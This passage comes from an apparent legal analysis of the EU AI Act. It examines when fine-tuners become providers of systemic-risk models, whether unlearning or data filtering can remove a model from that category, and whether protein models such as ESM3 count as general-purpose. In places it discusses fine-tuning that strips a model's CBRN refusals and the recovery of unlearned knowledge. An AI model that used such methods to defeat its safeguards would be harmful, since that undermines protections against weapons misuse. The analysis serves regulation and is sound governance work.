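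In the last step, Hacker and Holweg separate general risks from systemic ones. A company that significantly changes any risk relevant under the Act would take on the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and, for companies outside the EU, an authorised representative. It would take on the much heavier duties in Article 55 only if the change related to systemic risk. For example, if a model trained on news reports produces false claims that a real person committed a crime, the company would have the duties in Articles 53 and 54. Hacker and Holweg leave open whether such errors could amount to a systemic risk.

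A company that fine-tuned a frontier model on CBRN material would fairly clearly have Article 55 duties for its version. The original model is already in the systemic-risk category, and the Code of Practice treats CBRN as a systemic risk.

The test does much less for a mid-sized model outside the category. The company would have to document its training data and adopt a copyright policy, but neither reduces the danger of a weapon. It would have Article 55 duties only if the new risk met the legal definition of systemic risk, which requires high-impact capabilities. The test would make more companies count as providers, but it does not settle whether one dangerous skill can bring a model into the category.

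One of Hacker and Holweg's qualifications also works poorly for CBRN risks. They would treat a change as insubstantial if it improved several kinds of risk and worsened only one, provided the improvements mattered most for the model's purpose. Fine-tuning could make a drug-discovery assistant more accurate and less biased, but also better at designing toxins. Under this qualification, that change might count as insubstantial, despite their general rule that one substantially increased risk is enough to make a change substantial. To catch CBRN risks, the test would have to drop the qualification.

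### The burden on small firms

Hacker and Holweg answer the objection about cost by distinguishing a scan from full testing. Small firms that mainly adapt existing models could use a simpler process based on scanning, codes of conduct and documentation templates. This answer works for most of them. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own invoices, for example, can answer the CBRN question in one sentence.

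The reply is weaker for a small biotechnology firm whose scan does reveal a serious risk, because the full Article 55 duties would be a heavy burden for it. Hacker and Holweg propose intermediate duties to reduce this burden. A company making a substantial change would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change, and a company making a minor one would only analyse the consequences internally and document them. They suggested adding these rules through a revision of the Act, such as the Digital Omnibus, but the Omnibus did not include them, so a company that modifies a model still has either a provider's duties or none.

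### Legal certainty

Hacker and Holweg describe the compute threshold as a bright line, but their test is clear only for companies above it, which are normally providers. A company below it still has to decide whether its change created a "major" risk, for which they give examples but no measurable threshold.

Lawyers already disagree about the existing rules. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives two examples, a modest fine-tune that changes nothing important and a large one that passes the one-third mark and also materially shifts generality or raises systemic-risk concerns. A small fine-tune that sharply increases CBRN risk fits neither. In MLex's *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry suggested another possible reading, in which fine-tuning shifts duties significantly only if it makes the resulting application's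 purpose risky for health and fundamental rights. A general biology assistant might have a harmless purpose but dangerous abilities. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, published in June 2026, Teichmann was still calling for guidance on when a fine-tuner becomes a provider, perhaps based on how far the model's behaviour has changed.

A rule about specific data would be more predictable. Williams and colleagues consider covering any developer that fine-tunes a model on a dataset containing CBRN material, but note that such material would be hard to separate from general biology. A company working on vaccines would still not know whether its data counted as CBRN material.

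The objection therefore holds against a test that covers every kind of risk. It is weaker against a test limited to CBRN and a few other named dangers, because most companies could see at once that their work was unrelated. The companies left uncertain would mainly be those working in or near a dangerous field.

### Can a company know what it has changed?

Hacker and Holweg rely on research into emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning causes broad and unexpected changes in a model's behaviour. This research is a good reason not to assume that a small dataset is safe, but it also weakens the case for scanning, because if people cannot predict the effects from the training data, a company that reviews only the data and intended uses may miss them.

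Hacker and Holweg propose that the company run the same tests on the original and modified models and attribute any difference to the modification. They also propose a voluntary repository where providers would deposit original versions of their models for comparison.

This works if the company can use both models and has a suitable test. Customers who fine-tune through an online service may lack the access and information they need. Williams and colleagues note that such customers can weaken a model's safeguards without realising it, and may then be unable to repair them.

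Ignorance is a weaker excuse when a company deliberately fine-tunes a model on CBRN material. A company that trains a model on virology papers knows the subject of its data, so it can see that the model might pose a biological risk, even if it cannot measure that risk precisely.

### A narrower proposal

Williams and colleagues, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, are more cautious than Hacker and Holweg. They would start with voluntary guidance and with duties on original developers to anticipate dangerous modifications. Governments would then monitor the results and add duties for modifiers if necessary. They are cautious partly because no one has so far traced much harm to modified models, although they note that a causal link is difficult to prove.

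If governments did regulate modifiers, Williams and colleagues would apply the rules only to companies that modified an already regulated model. The company must also have significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or have had other reasons to believe that its change could create an unacceptable risk. These could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. A covered company would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

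They suggest that heavy use of compute might initially mean 10% of the threshold for regulating an original model. Under the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10^24 FLOP, about 4,000 times the compute of the specialist fine-tune in the earlier example. But compute is only one possible sign of danger in their scheme, so a small CBRN fine-tune could still qualify because of its performance.

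The table applies the tests to four fine-tunes that use very little compute.

| Fine-tune | One-third rule | Hacker and Holweg | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model trained on company invoices | Not a provider | Not a provider, after a short scan | Not covered |
| Frontier model with its CBRN refusals deliberately removed | Not a provider | Provider with Article 55 duties | Covered |
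| Frontier model made much better at dangerous biology | Not a provider | Provider with Article 55 duties | Covered if the company had reason to expect unacceptable risk |
| Mid-sized model outside the category, made much better at dangerous biology | Not a provider | Provider with ordinary duties; Article 55 uncertain | Not covered if regulation extends only to models with systemic risk |

Williams and colleagues would place duties on modifiers only if the original model is regulated, because they want those duties to reinforce the existing system rather than extend it. But they accept that a less advanced model could pose unacceptable risks after significant enhancement. In the EU, whether someone who modified such a model had duties would depend on whether "regulated" meant every general-purpose model or only those with systemic risk.

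### Why not leave it to the original developer?

The Commission expects original providers to anticipate most modifications to models with systemic risk, and some of its critics' principles support this expectation. Teichmann would divide duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, and he counts adapting a model to design chemical weapons among the risks an original developer can foresee. Hacker and Holweg argue, when discussing models that write code, that one developer can usually reduce a danger at its source more cheaply than a thousand downstream companies can.

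But an original developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and it cannot predict every use of an online fine-tuning service. Williams and colleagues describe another loophole, in which a developer barred from training on certain data could set up a separate company to do so. In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang argues that the law should not treat fine-tuning as ordinary use because it restructures a model's capabilities and risks.

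Placing duties only on modifiers could also reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a general-purpose developer builds an AI system, a specialist adapts it, and the two share the revenue. In the model, weak rules for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both improve safety and performance. An academic commentary in Fast Company Middle East makes the related point that regulation helps determine which firm invests in safety and which waits for another to pay.

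The result is theoretical, but it is relevant to the mid-sized biology model, whose original developer has no systemic-risk duties. Placing light duties on the fine-tuner alone would resemble the arrangement that backfires. Hacker and Holweg want both the original developer and the fine-tuner to have responsibilities, which avoids much of this problem when the original model is in the systemic-risk category.

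Other industries offer some support for judging modifications by their effects. Williams and colleagues give the example of aviation, where a company that alters a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate. Regulators examine how the change affects the whole aircraft, and are less strict about changes that have no appreciable effect on weight, balance or strength. Even a cheap alteration can need approval if it makes the aircraft less safe.

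### What the existing text allows

Supporters of a risk-based test can find a basis for it in the current rules. Article 51(1)(a) classifies models by their capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption. The European Commission describes the changes that make a modifier a provider as changes to a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the trigger the same way and adds that fine-tuning may meet it.

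A small fine-tune that significantly increased a frontier model's CBRN risk could therefore give the company Article 55 duties without any change to the Act or the Guidelines. The argument is less straightforward if the original model is outside the systemic-risk category. Legally, a model without high-impact capabilities has no systemic risk to increase, however dangerous its new skill, so the outcome depends on what "high-impact capabilities" means.

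### One dangerous skill, or ability overall?

Article 3(64) leaves open whether a model must match the most advanced models overall or in just one field. The wording gives some support to the one-field reading, because the Article contains no word such as "overall" or "all". Developers also record capabilities through separate tests of separate skills. Annex XIII refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of input and output, which suggests that a model can have high-impact capabilities without excelling at everything. An image generator, for example, might qualify without being able to write software. The one-field reading also fits the Act's purpose, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if it translates poorly.

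The main argument for the overall reading is that the alternative would cover far too many models. Companies often fine-tune models to match the best ones at a particular job. If matching them in one field were enough, an excellent model for summarising medical records might enter the systemic-risk category. A provider can argue under Article 52(2) that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but many providers of harmless specialised models would then have to do so. Limiting the rule to dangerous skills would avoid the problem, but there is no reference to danger in Article 3(64).

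The European Commission supports the overall reading, at least implicitly. It treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'", and describes systemic risks as specific to such models. The compute presumption also fits this reading, since compute predicts average performance better than it predicts skill at a single task. And the power to designate models with "equivalent" capabilities would be less necessary if one outstanding skill were already enough.

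The overall reading is probably the better interpretation of Article 51(1)(a). Classification under that provision is automatic, so companies need to be able to tell when their duties begin, which would be very difficult if excellence in any single field were enough. But the one-field reading arguably serves the Act's purpose better, and a court could still adopt it.

Even then, the fine-tuned model would have to match the most advanced models in CBRN ability, whether the standard is fixed or moves with the frontier. A weak model that improved greatly but became only moderately good at dangerous biology would stay outside the category.

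### Designating the biology model

Designation can bring in a model that does not qualify automatically. Hacker and Holweg see the Annex XIII criteria as a remedy for cases in which the compute presumption misclassifies a model, and a CBRN fine-tune could be one such case.

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes it on virology, and supplies it to 300 businesses. The model's training compute is a fifth of the threshold for the presumption, and 300 is far below the 10,000 business users at which the Act presumes high reach. The model is also unremarkable in size and has few end-users. These criteria all weigh against designation.

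The Commission's best ground would be criterion (e), on benchmarks and evaluations, because the word "including" before its examples means that tests of CBRN ability could also count. It could make a weaker argument under criterion (b) that a carefully selected set of virology data might count towards the quality of the training data. Criterion (d) would also offer a weaker argument if the fine-tuning taught the model to work with DNA or protein sequences.

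Strong evidence on one criterion could outweigh the rest, and the Commission could also rely on the model's "impact". Under Article 3(65), foreseeable harm to public health or security can make a risk's impact significant, which supports treating a grave biological danger as an equivalent impact. A provider could reply that Annex XIII measures impact mainly by numbers of users. The Commission probably has the better argument, but it would need convincing evidence of what the model enables people to do, not just a high score on a single biology exam.

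If a different company had done the fine-tuning, the Commission would also have to show that this company was a provider. The Commission could find that the fine-tuning had significantly changed the model's capabilities, even though the compute was far below one-third, and then designate the modified model. It would be harder to rely on a change in systemic risk, because the base model had no systemic risk in the legal sense.

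The European Commission notes that a designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. Designation may also come too late, since the extra duties do not apply retroactively. If the provider had already published the weights, others could have downloaded the model before anyone had a duty to assess its systemic risks.

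## Whether removing CBRN knowledge is a legal ground for leaving the category

A provider cannot fine-tune a model back below 10^25 FLOP, because even unlearning adds to the compute total. For the 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, unlearning on 100 million tokens would add about 0.0006% to the total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute presumption would still apply, and the provider would have to rebut it.

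Hacker and Holweg point out that modifying a model until it is too narrow to count as general-purpose is another way to escape the duties. Removing CBRN knowledge does not make a model that narrow, since the model can still write, translate and program. That leaves two procedures, both set out in the European Commission's *Article 52*.

### Contesting the status at notification

Article 52(2) applies to providers whose models meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a), usually by passing the compute threshold. With its notification, such a provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics".

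The European Commission accepts two lines of argument. The provider can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and therefore poses no systemic risk in the legal sense. Or it can concede that the model has those capabilities but argue that, for some other reason, the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* mentions both lines but gives no example of such a reason.

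The procedure runs as follows:

1. The provider attaches its arguments to its notification, which is due within two weeks. It bears the burden of producing evidence against the presumption.
2. The evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the model's architecture and size, the way they selected and processed the training data, and the tools they expect it to use.
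3. The Commission considers whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It takes into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is easier to explain away than 3.8 × 10^25.
4. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision and lets it respond. The final decision must give reasons.

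If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, it confirms the model's systemic-risk status, and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. Submitting arguments does not suspend the duties, so the provider must comply while it waits for a decision, even if it expects to succeed. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider.

A provider whose arguments the Commission has accepted must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that the decision rested on seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. For example, if the Commission accepted the arguments partly because tests showed that the model knew little about pathogens, the provider would probably have to notify again if it trained the model further on biology or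 if researchers recovered the missing knowledge. The Commission can also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, asked in an accompanying statement for a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting the presumption. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains detailed procedures for model evaluations and fines, but none for arguments under Article 52.

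### Reassessment after designation

Article 52(5) applies to providers whose models the Commission has designated on the basis of Annex XIII. The provider may request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation, and its reasons must have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider may ask again after another six months.

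The timing of the removal therefore matters. Suppose the Commission designates a model in January and the provider unlearns its CBRN knowledge in April. The removal is a new reason, and the provider can submit its request in July. If the provider had removed the knowledge the previous autumn, it would have needed to raise this before the Commission made its decision. It might argue that new tests of the earlier removal are a new reason, but the article is unclear on this.

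### Models that fall between the two procedures

Neither Article 52(2) nor Article 52(5) clearly covers a provider that notified the Commission of a frontier model in 2025 and removed the model's CBRN knowledge in 2026. A provider has to present its Article 52(2) arguments with its notification, and this provider has already notified. Article 52(5) applies only to models that the Commission designated under Article 52(4), and this model entered the category automatically. Article 52(5) also does not cover a model that the Commission designated because its provider had failed to notify.

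The provider could still write to the Commission and argue that its model no longer meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), though Article 52 gives it no right to a decision. Article 52(6) gives the provider's argument some support, because it requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, which suggests that models can come off the list.

The timing of the notification suits data filtering better than unlearning. A provider has to plan its filtering before pre-training starts, and it normally has to notify the Commission around then too, so it can describe the filtering in its notification. Unlearning happens after pre-training, when the two-week notification deadline has usually passed. At best, the provider could forecast the effect of unlearning in its notification.

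### The exclusion of mitigations

In paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says that mitigations, whether in place or planned, are not suitable grounds for excluding a model from the category. It reasons that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can count these mitigations towards its duties under Article 55.

This makes sense for safeguards around a model. Providers of frontier models generally have some, and if safeguards were a ground for leaving the category, a company with a very dangerous model could escape the duty to check that they worked. Disregarding safeguards also fits the structure of the Act. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A safeguard that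 leaves a model's capabilities intact should therefore not affect the model's status.

The same logic helps a provider that really has reduced a capability. Paragraph 40 covers only the argument that a model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk, not the argument that it lacks those capabilities. A provider could therefore try to use having removed CBRN knowledge as evidence that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and its chances of success depend on how it removed the knowledge.

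### Refusal training

A provider could argue that the law should ignore a capability that no user can use. A model that always declines questions about weapons gives people no more help than one that lacks the information to answer them.

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, and Recital 110 counts the potential to remove guardrails as a factor in systemic risk. The Code of Practice separates a model's capabilities from its propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) and puts CBRN among the capabilities, while refusal training mainly changes a propensity. Under the Code, evaluators must try at least as hard as relevant malicious users would to bring out what a model can do, for example by fine-tuning it. The European Commission also lists refusal training as an example of a safety mitigation, so paragraph 40 almost certainly excludes it as a ground for leaving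 the category.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is a harder case because it aims to remove the knowledge from the weights. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) treats guardrails and other ways of suppressing outputs as a separate subject.

They also give a formal definition of successful unlearning. Call the original model M, the data it should forget D_f and the rest of its training data D_r. A is the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Both involve chance, so each could produce many different models, some more likely than others. U counts as an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every set B of possible results:

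P[U(M; D_f, D_r) is in B] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D_r) is in B] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the more closely the unlearned model resembles one trained from scratch without the forgotten data. If both are zero, the two models are statistically indistinguishable, which Marino and colleagues call exact unlearning. It would be odd for the law to give credit for data filtering but not for exact unlearning, since both would produce the same kind of model.

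A provider could rarely prove that it had met this standard. Marino and colleagues note that measuring the resemblance directly is computationally infeasible for large models, so researchers use substitutes such as test scores. The definition also concerns data rather than abilities. Even if a provider removes the influence of every document about weapons, the model may be able to work out dangerous answers from the ordinary science it retains. Removing that science too could make the model much less useful.

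There are also good arguments for calling unlearning a mitigation. Marino and colleagues themselves suggest unlearning CBRN knowledge as a way to meet providers' Article 55 duty to reduce systemic risk. They wrote before the Guidelines and did not discuss leaving the category, but their description fits the ordinary meaning of "mitigation", because a provider that deletes weapons knowledge does so to reduce a risk. The Code does not name unlearning among its examples of mitigations, but the list is open-ended. Its preamble encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks while preserving useful biomedical capabilities, which is what targeted unlearning tries to do. Finally, if unlearning allowed a provider to leave the category, Article 55 would no longer require that provider to check that the unlearning had worked.

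Unlearning intended as a mitigation can also reduce a model's capabilities. Paragraph 40 is probably best read to mean that a provider cannot argue that unlearning has made a highly capable model safe, but can submit the unlearned model's test results as evidence that it is not highly capable. Those tests should include serious attempts to recover the knowledge, because if a little fine-tuning restores it, the capability was only hidden.

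### Data filtering

Filtering the training data gives a provider its best argument for leaving the category, because a model that never learned about CBRN weapons has no CBRN capability to mitigate. The European Commission lists "data curation and processing techniques" among the information that can help show whether a model has high-impact capabilities.

However, the Code also lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety mitigation. Paragraph 40 covers planned mitigations too, and a provider that notifies the Commission before pre-training can only describe its filtering as a plan. On a strict reading, the Commission could dismiss the whole argument.

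That reading is probably too strict. The Code's example of filtering concerns data that could give a model undesirable propensities, such as reasoning traces that misrepresent how it reached an answer, rather than data that teaches it something dangerous. The choice of training data also determines what a model can do, which a refusal does not. The Commission would be in a stronger position if it accepted filtering as relevant evidence and then checked whether the filtering had worked.

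### Whether the exclusion applies to designated models

Paragraph 40 appears in the part of the Guidelines on contesting a model's status at notification. The part on reassessment under Article 52(5) has no equivalent.

A designated provider could argue that the omission matters. The test in Article 52(5) is whether the model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks, and the provider must give reasons that have arisen since the designation. A change the provider has made to the model since then could clearly be such a reason. If the Commission ignored all such changes, the provider could do little except wait for its users to leave or for other models to overtake its own.

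However, the Commission's reasons for excluding mitigations apply regardless of how a model entered the category. It would also be strange if a designated provider could leave by filtering its model's outputs, while a provider that had properly notified the Commission could not.

Annex XIII offers a way to resolve this, because the Commission must base its reassessment on the criteria there. None of them concerns safeguards, so refusals and output filters have no obvious place in the analysis. But criterion (e), on benchmarks and evaluations, covers what a model can do. If unlearning has lowered the model's CBRN performance under thorough testing, the provider has a relevant argument, even if the Commission also calls unlearning a mitigation.

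### Why removal does little for a frontier model

Even if the Commission accepted that a frontier model had lost its CBRN capability, the model would almost certainly stay in the category. It would still pose risks of cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the other three risks that signatories of the Code must always assess. CBRN is also only one of 14 capabilities that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. Others include operating autonomously, evading human oversight and automating AI research.

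The dispute over whether "high-impact capabilities" means overall ability or excellence in a single field doesn't affect whether removing CBRN knowledge takes a model out of the category. If it means overall ability, losing one narrow subject barely changes how the model compares with other frontier models. If a single field is enough, the model still qualifies because of, for example, its programming ability. The single-field reading would make it easier for a CBRN fine-tune to bring a model into the category and harder for a provider to take one out by removing CBRN knowledge.

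Removing CBRN knowledge is more useful to a provider whose model is only just above the compute threshold and well behind the frontier. Such a provider would mainly argue that its model is unremarkable overall. The Commission could accept that argument and still designate the model because it has a dangerous capability in one area. Evidence that the model knows little about CBRN weapons would make that less likely.

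### A stronger case for a small designated model

A provider has the best chance of getting a model out of the category when CBRN ability was the main reason for the designation. Suppose the Commission had designated the small virology model described earlier because of its results in biological weapons tests, and nothing else about the model supported the designation. If the provider removed the dangerous knowledge and independent testers could not recover it, the Commission would have little reason to keep the model in the category.

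The company could also withdraw the virology version and go back to the model from before fine-tuning. This would be more convincing than unlearning, because the earlier weights never contained what the fine-tuning added. The company would only have to show that the earlier model was not itself dangerous.

Either approach becomes much weaker if the company has published the virology version's weights, because it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. Under the Code, a "model" generally includes the versions that together create its systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. In the Guidelines, the Commission takes a similarly broad view of what counts as one model. Even if the company produced a clean version, the Commission could reasonably refuse to lift the designation if the dangerous one was still in use. The same objection would apply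 to a frontier provider that released an unlearned version to the public but supplied the original to selected customers.

### Who removes the knowledge

When the original provider does the unlearning, the model is still the same model under the lifecycle rule and keeps its status. To change that status, the provider has to use one of the procedures in Article 52 or persuade the Commission informally. If the provider filters the data and pre-trains again, the result is a new model, and the provider can present arguments under Article 52(2) again with any new notification.

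Downstream modifiers almost always use far less than a third of the original compute for unlearning, so they do not normally become providers. Modifiers who are not providers have no provider duties to escape, and they cannot use either procedure in Article 52, because both are only for providers. The original provider's status also stays the same, because its own model still has the knowledge. If a hospital group removed CBRN knowledge from a frontier model for its own use, it would have a safer model, but neither its legal position nor the original provider's would change.

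The result would be similar under Hacker and Holweg's test, since simply removing dangerous knowledge adds no major risk.

A modifier above the one-third threshold becomes a provider, and if the original model was in the category, the modified version is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The modifier can argue in its notification, under Article 52(2), that its model should not be in the category, which the original provider may no longer be able to do. But most of the compute needed to reach the threshold would go to training other than removing CBRN knowledge, which would probably make the model more capable and the argument harder to win. Hacker and Holweg would let such a modifier avoid provider status if it produced extensive evidence that its change was not substantial. The Commission's one-third figure is only indicative, so a modifier could try the same argument under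 the Guidelines.

### Leaving the category by standing still

A model might also leave the category without changing, because newer models have overtaken it. This depends on whether "the most advanced" in Article 3(64) means the best models at any given time or those above a fixed level.

When a provider contests the presumption, the European Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, rather than whether it reaches a fixed level. If a company notified the Commission in December 2026 of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would compare it with the frontier models of that month, which are much more advanced than those of 2024.

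Hacker and Holweg argue for a largely fixed standard for which models count as the most advanced. They would define these as the models that led the field when the Act entered into force in August 2024, or as those above a capability threshold that rises only slowly. This would give companies more certainty. They write that under a moving standard, GPT-4 could have lost its systemic-risk status when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the largest Llama 3.1 model when Meta released Llama 4, although neither had become safer. They think the risk from older models may even grow, because developers tend to pay less attention to their safety. They also consider a moving standard practically impossible to reconcile with the fixed compute threshold in Article 51(2).

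The last argument is weaker than they suggest. Article 51(3) empowers the Commission to adjust the thresholds so that they continue to reflect the state of the art, so the legislators did not expect 10^25 FLOP to last for ever. Even if the threshold stays fixed, the ground for rebutting the presumption can change over time. Providers whose models meet the threshold must notify the Commission, and whether they can then leave the category depends on how those models compare with the current frontier.

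The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also favour a category that follows the frontier. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. The Code itself exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable model is available for anyone to download, probably because thieves would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

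For CBRN, however, a fixed standard has clear advantages. Making a biological weapon does not become harder as AI models improve, so a model that could help someone do it in 2026 could still help in 2030. Even if better models exist by then, a malicious user may find an older model with published weights more useful than a newer one with strong safeguards.

The Commission's reading fits the words "most advanced" better, and it is the one providers currently have to deal with. It has awkward consequences for CBRN, because a frontier model could remain in the category even after its provider removed all its CBRN knowledge. The provider of a new model well behind the frontier could persuade the Commission to exclude it with all such knowledge intact, although the Commission could still designate that model.

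Even on the moving reading, an older model does not automatically lose its systemic-risk status. The compute presumption still applies, and a provider that has already notified the Commission faces the same gap in Article 52 as one that removes knowledge after notification.

### Lighter duties under the Code of Practice

Removing CBRN knowledge can still reduce what a provider has to do. The European Commission's safety chapter has lighter rules for "similarly safe or safer" models, which a provider compares with a "safe reference model" one risk at a time.

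The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must know enough about it, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. For CBRN, another model then qualifies as similarly safe or safer if:

- the provider foresees no materially different way in which it could contribute to CBRN harm;
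- it scores no higher than the reference model on tests of both general and CBRN capabilities, apart from negligible or minor differences that do not materially increase the risk;
- the provider knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

With the original as the reference model, a version of an existing model with its CBRN knowledge removed could easily meet these conditions. The provider would not need to use independent external evaluators for CBRN risk or give outside researchers free access to study that risk after release. It could also stop sending the AI Office a full report on the model every six months, but only if the model was similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the provider had identified.

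A new frontier model with filtered training data would usually fail the test. It might know less about weapons than its predecessor, but its general capabilities would probably be higher, and the provider has to compare both. The Code may include general capabilities in the comparison because a more capable model could be dangerous in the same field in other ways.

These rules do not change a model's status. The provider must still identify and analyse CBRN risk, because the Code requires this for every model in the category. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as safe, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the work it had skipped.

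### Decisions so far

The Commission has had the power to accept or reject arguments under Article 52 since 2 August 2025. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published any such decision, on CBRN removal or any other ground. The enforcement work reported in the press concerns other matters. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) appeared in October, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

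A provider may have tried even though no decisions have been published. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the category, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but does not require it to publish its decisions on providers' arguments. If the Commission accepted a provider's arguments, the public might see only that the model was missing from the list.

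## Specialised biology models that may not count as general-purpose

Only a general-purpose model, one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, can fall into the systemic-risk category. This applies even when the Commission uses its power of designation, because Article 51 covers only general-purpose models. A specialised model that designs proteins could therefore be dangerous and stay outside the category, however much compute its training took. A language model might also leave the category if it lost so many of its other skills that it was no longer general-purpose.

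### The test for generality

Under the European Commission's indicative test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission counts computer code as text. It singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It includes image and video generators because they can produce many different things on request.

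The compute figure in the April 2025 draft was ten times lower. The Commission raised it after concluding that the smallest models among its examples came from universities and other non-commercial groups and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

A model that passes the test is still not general-purpose if its abilities are narrow, as with the speech transcriber in the Commission's example. A model that fails the test is general-purpose if it "exceptionally" proves widely capable, but the Guidelines contain no example of such a model.

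Another of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to simulate weather patterns or physical systems, is closer to biology. This model fails the test because it generates no language. The Commission adds that a narrow range of tasks would confirm this result, but it does not discuss a scientific model that can do many different things within its field.

### The case of ESM3

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine one such family of models in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A user supplies some of this information, such as part of the sequence or keywords for the desired function, and the model predicts the rest, returning a sequence or a set of atomic coordinates. Researchers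 can compare thousands of variants this way before making any in a laboratory.

ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. The smallest is free to download for academic and research use. EvolutionaryScale supplies the other two through an online service with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the smallest version, because a malicious user could most easily copy and run it. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the threshold for a general-purpose model. That figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, attributes 10^24 FLOP to ESM3-large, and the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter for each token points the same way. With the 771 billion training tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, it gives:

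- smallest version: 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP
- largest version: 6 × (9.8 × 10^10) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

Unless EvolutionaryScale ran the smallest version through its data more than 15 times, that version used less than 10^23 FLOP and fails both the compute and language parts of the test. The largest version fails only on language. The version that is easiest to misuse is therefore the furthest from meeting the Commission's test for a general-purpose model.

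### How dangerous is it?

Qureshi and colleagues assess the danger using a "biorisk chain" of seven steps an attacker would have to complete, from forming the intention to releasing a biological agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these easier: design, learning, building and weaponisation.

Easing several steps matters because the chances multiply. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole chain is:

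P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

If a tool raised the chance of success at each of four steps by a fifth, P would roughly double, since 1.2^4 is about 2.1. But if the attacker had almost no chance at another step, P would stay close to zero even after doubling. This helps to explain why researchers disagree about biological tools. Qureshi and colleagues cite Sandberg and Nelson, who argue mathematically that making several steps easier raises the overall risk, and Peppin and others, who think current tools are unlikely to add much to it.

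The ratings for ESM3 are subjective. Qureshi and colleagues based them on the model's documentation, without experiments, and they acknowledge that the chain treats obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) also reports that biological models still generalise poorly, notably when predicting the effects of viral mutations. ESM3 may therefore pose little danger today, but a much more capable successor that worked only with proteins would have the same difficulty meeting the legal definition of a general-purpose model.

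### ESM3 under the Act

The table sets ESM3 against the main criteria.

| Criterion | ESM3 |
|---|---|
| Can be built into many downstream products (Article 3(63)) | Yes |
| At least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data (Recital 98) | Yes, in all three sizes |
| Significant generality and a wide range of distinct tasks (Article 3(63)) | Disputed, since it does several tasks but all concern proteins |
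| More than 10^23 FLOP (Guidelines) | Largest version yes, smallest probably no |
| Generates language, or images or video from text (Guidelines) | No, if "language" means human language |
| Handles biological sequences (Annex XIII) | Yes |
| More than 10^25 FLOP (Article 51(2)) | No |

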